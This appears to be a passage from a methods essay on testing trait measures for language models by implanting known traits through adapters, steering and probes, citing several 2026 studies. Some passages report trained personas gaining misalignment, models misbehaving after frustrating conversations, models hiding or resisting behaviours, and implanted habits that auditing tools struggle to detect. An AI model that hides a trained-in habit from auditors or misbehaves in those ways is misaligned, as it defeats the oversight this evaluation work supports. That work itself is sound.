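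The factor doesn't measure the strength of the trait, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour aggressive treatment for young patients in multiple-choice medical questions. At full strength, one version chose the biased answer in 72% of the relevant questions. Scaling the adapter down to 0.8 did not lower this rate, and the bias fell below the researchers' minimum only at 0.6 and under. A scale of 0.5 could therefore produce most of the digressions or hardly any, so the tester has to measure the actual rate at every setting.

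Training can also overshoot. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes an adapter meant to counter a small rhetorical habit of language models, in which they correct a phrase to strengthen it. The adapter removed the habit altogether, leaving the model below the rate found in human writing. The essay suggests scaling the adapter to reach the human rate. A test for subtle traits needs this kind of fine adjustment.

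### Steering the activations

The remaining option is *steering*, which means adding a trait's direction to the network's activations while it runs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* explains how to derive such directions automatically from a definition of the trait and shows that adding them changes the character the model expresses. The tester can set the steering strength without any training.

But strong steering produces strange text. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compared several ways of giving models a Big Five profile. Two copies of a model, each with its own random profile, talked for ten turns, and raters said which copy showed more of a given trait and how natural the dialogue sounded. The table shows the human ratings of dialogues by Llama 3 8B. The last row is the paper's own method, which puts a learned sequence of numbers before the conversation and then trains an adapter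 to make the replies more natural.

| Method | Raters chose the right copy | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering made the trait slightly easier to recognise than an instruction did, but the steered dialogues no longer sounded like conversation. A digression test that passes on a steered model may have detected only incoherent rambling, which an ordinary digressive model doesn't produce.

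### Whether a graded trait shows in conversation

FATE-5 is also the most precise attempt so far to set a trait to a chosen level. The user specifies a target between 0 and 100 for each Big Five trait. Cho and colleagues trained the system partly on two questionnaires and tested it on two others, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising answers. When they raised one trait's target from 0 to 100, the questionnaire scores followed almost perfectly (r = .97 to .99). The typical error for a random profile was 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the model, compared with about 29 points for always guessing 50.

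LLM judges who read the dialogues picked the copy with the higher target only 73% to 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some errors are expected because, if the targets are spread evenly, 19% of random pairs differ by less than 10 points, which even a good reader might miss. But the results show that near-perfect questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how visible a trait is in conversation. Using separate questionnaires for training and testing doesn't solve this, since both are self-reports.

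The questionnaire training still mattered for the dialogues. When Cho and colleagues left it out, the judges' accuracy on Llama fell from 75.3% to 51.3%. This result is compatible with the weak link between self-reports and behaviour in ordinary models, because FATE-5's training deliberately connects the two.

Someone validating a digression test can use the dialogue task, but should report readers' accuracy by the size of the difference in digression rate. Suppose readers pick the more digressive version 55% of the time when the rates differ by 2 points and 85% of the time when they differ by 10. An average over all pairs wouldn't show how large the difference must be for readers to notice it.

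### What else the training changes

A version trained to digress may differ from the original in many other ways, and the measure may respond to one of those instead. *Persona Cartography* included a control adapter, trained by the same method but with instructions not to vary on any Big Five trait, so it should have had little effect. The researchers checked how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly said it had made a mistake. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

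A tester who compared only the agreeable version with the original would have attributed to agreeableness an effect that came largely from the training method. The tester also needs to compare the agreeable version with the control. If the original digresses in 4% of turns, the control version in 6% and the digressive version in 9% (again for illustration), the training method accounts for 2 points of the increase and the trait for 3.

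An adapter filled with random numbers is a weaker control than one trained on an unrelated trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used adapters for another purpose, attaching them to a model during training to keep it from learning an unwanted trait. Random adapters of the same size had practically no effect, so they would not have revealed that adapters trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted one in several experiments, though less than adapters meant for that trait did.

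*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much training for one trait affects others. The researchers used the 11 persona adapters that Maiya and colleagues had released for Qwen 2.5 7B and scored each version of the model on all 11 personas. The models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers without seeing names, and the researchers converted the judgements into Elo scores. Training for a persona raised that persona's score by 156 points on average. The sarcastic version also gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. All ten adapters for other personas lowered the score for goodness, including the one for "loving".

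When the researchers used a system prompt instead of training, sarcasm was no longer associated with misalignment. The judges found the prompted sarcasm theatrical and the trained sarcasm quietly hostile. The mathematical persona gained 223 points from training and lost 26 with a prompt. Two models labeled with the same trait can therefore behave quite differently, and a measure that works on one may fail on the other.

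These figures come from one small model, and all of the dilemmas were about AI risk, which may have made sarcasm look sinister more often than everyday requests would. The judges also included the misaligned models. The result is a good reason to check for side effects, but it is weak evidence about which ones will occur.

Side effects of training also complicate the look-alike test. If a version trained to be verbose gets a higher digression score, the measure may be counting verbosity as digression, or the training may have made the model digress more. Two people should check the flagged passages against the criteria sheet before the tester concludes that the measure is at fault.

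An early digression in a long conversation changes what the user says next, so the digressive version and the control soon have different conversations. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when testing adapters meant to make a model less frustrated, by giving the original model and every adapted version the same conversation histories, all written by the original. One adapter lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the next reply by 18.5 percentage points, but only 3.8 of these were specific to histories in which the user had rejected the model's work. The adapted models also misbehaved less after neutral histories. For digressiveness, the tester can give each version the same unfinished conversations and count digressions only in the next reply.

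### Reading a trait from the activations

A known trait is also useful for testing measures that bypass the text. A *linear probe* is a formula that estimates a trait from a model's activations:

s = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that gives the trait's direction, b is a constant, and s is the estimated score. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, fitted such probes for the Big Five. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-statement questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They then gave the model these explanations as descriptions of its character, recorded its activations while it answered ordinary questions, and found the directions that best predicted the questionnaire scores.

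The probes clearly separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from adjectives for the low end, although the adjectives weren't used to fit them. This shows that the directions capture more than the questionnaire's wording, but not that they can rank two chatbots by how sociable they are with users. The scores came from how Llama models the characters, and a chatbot's traits have to be inferred from its behavior rather than from a word that names them.

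Probes appeal to testers mainly because they score every turn without a judge. They might also detect a tendency that rarely shows in the text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audits models through their activations because prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviours a model hides or resists. But probes require access to a model's activations, which developers of commercial chatbots seldom give to outsiders.

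Frising and Balcells also steered Llama with the directions. In a forced-choice task, Llama picked the five statements out of ten that fitted it best, such as "I make friends easily" or "I don't talk a lot". Steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. In open answers, such as replies to a dissatisfied customer, steering seemed to change very little. When the prompt contained a description of an extravert, steering had no visible effect even on the forced choices.

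The difference has several possible explanations. A forced choice may depend on a narrow preference between a few options, which a small change can reverse, while a reply to a customer takes most of its content from the request. The researchers suggest that the situation overrides the steering, as the character description did. They also added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, and its influence may fade over a long answer. Finally, a Big Five trait averages many different habits, and no single direction may exist for all of them. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which also measures traits from activations, relies on personas changing the activations approximately linearly. Frising and Balcells are less sure that the relationship is linear.

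They found no effect in the open answers, but they did not test whether their method could detect one. They judged the answers by reading through them, without a scoring method, and acknowledge that the effect may have been real but subtle. To test the method, they could have included answers with a known, mild degree of extraversion and checked whether readers noticed it.

### Whether implanted traits are easier to detect

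The main objection to this kind of validation is that an implanted trait may be easier to detect than a natural one. A chatbot's odd habits emerge as by-products of training on a huge mixture of data. Training a model on a few thousand digressions may create a cruder habit, and a measure that detects it may miss a natural one.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools that read a model's activations. They used seven training methods to give models with about a billion parameters one of three habits, and adjusted the training until versions with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily the tools identified the habit still depended heavily on the training method. The habit was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original post-training data, or when the model had learned it from another model's conversations.

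The objection is weaker for measures that use only text. For most of these models, an LLM given ordinary samples of their output could hardly ever name the habit, so the differences were mostly in the activations. The main exception was the submarine habit in some models trained on synthetic documents, which the researchers left out of their main comparison. Training can also leave other traces in the text. When Wang and colleagues mixed general chat data into the training, bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of one set of models' written reasoning, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. A judge could learn to recognise the bullet points instead of the trait.

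Crude training doesn't always make a trait easier to find. Among the medical models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more evidence of the bias in their reasoning and activations. But among those with a gender bias, models that had kept more of their general chat quality showed less evidence of it in their activations. The tester therefore can't assume that the real threshold is a little higher than the measured one.

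Better training reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues recommend training the model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate, leaving out general chat data by default, and scaling the adapter down as far as possible while keeping the behaviour. The tester should also produce the trait in at least two ways, preferably including one that Szablewski and colleagues found hard to detect, and report the highest threshold.

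The most direct check uses natural examples. While calibrating the judge, the tester will have collected real digressions by ordinary models. If the judge catches 95% of the implanted digressions but only 50% of the natural ones, the threshold with 167 conversations rises from about 6.7% to 8%, which is tolerable, assuming that people check the judge's flags. The tester can also mix natural and implanted digressions and ask readers to sort them. If the readers can't tell them apart, the implanted ones are realistic enough for a measure based on text. A few traits also have a natural model organism. For example, a developer with access to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o could use it to check a sycophancy test.

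### Pass or fail for the digressiveness test

The table gives standards for the digressiveness test and an invented set of results. The "measured rate" includes a correction for digressions the judge misses. The 1.5-point allowance covers the uncertainty in both the measured and real rates.

| Version | Real rate | Standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, two batches compared | 4% | Finds a difference in about 5% of comparisons | 5% | Pass |
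| Control adapter | 4% | Measured rate within 1.5 points of the real one | 4.4% | Pass |
| Digressive adapter | 7% | Differs from the control in at least 80% of comparisons | 83% | Pass |
| Digressive model taught by another model's conversations | 7% | The same | 68% | Fail |
| The same, with a stronger habit | 10% | The same | 98% | Pass |
| Instruction that fades | 12%, falling to 6% | Finds the fall in at least 80% of batches | 96% | Pass |
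| Verbose adapter | 4% | Measured rate within 1.5 points of the real one | 4.7% | Pass |
| Cautious adapter | 4% | The same | 6.8% | Fail |

These results support a detection threshold of 10%. The tester can claim 7% only if a larger test detects the 7% version that this one missed. The cautious adapter's result suggests that the people checking the flags counted some safety warnings as digressions. The tester should rewrite the scoring sheet's question about safety and repeat the check with new conversations. Until the measure passes, it could score a careful model as digressive.
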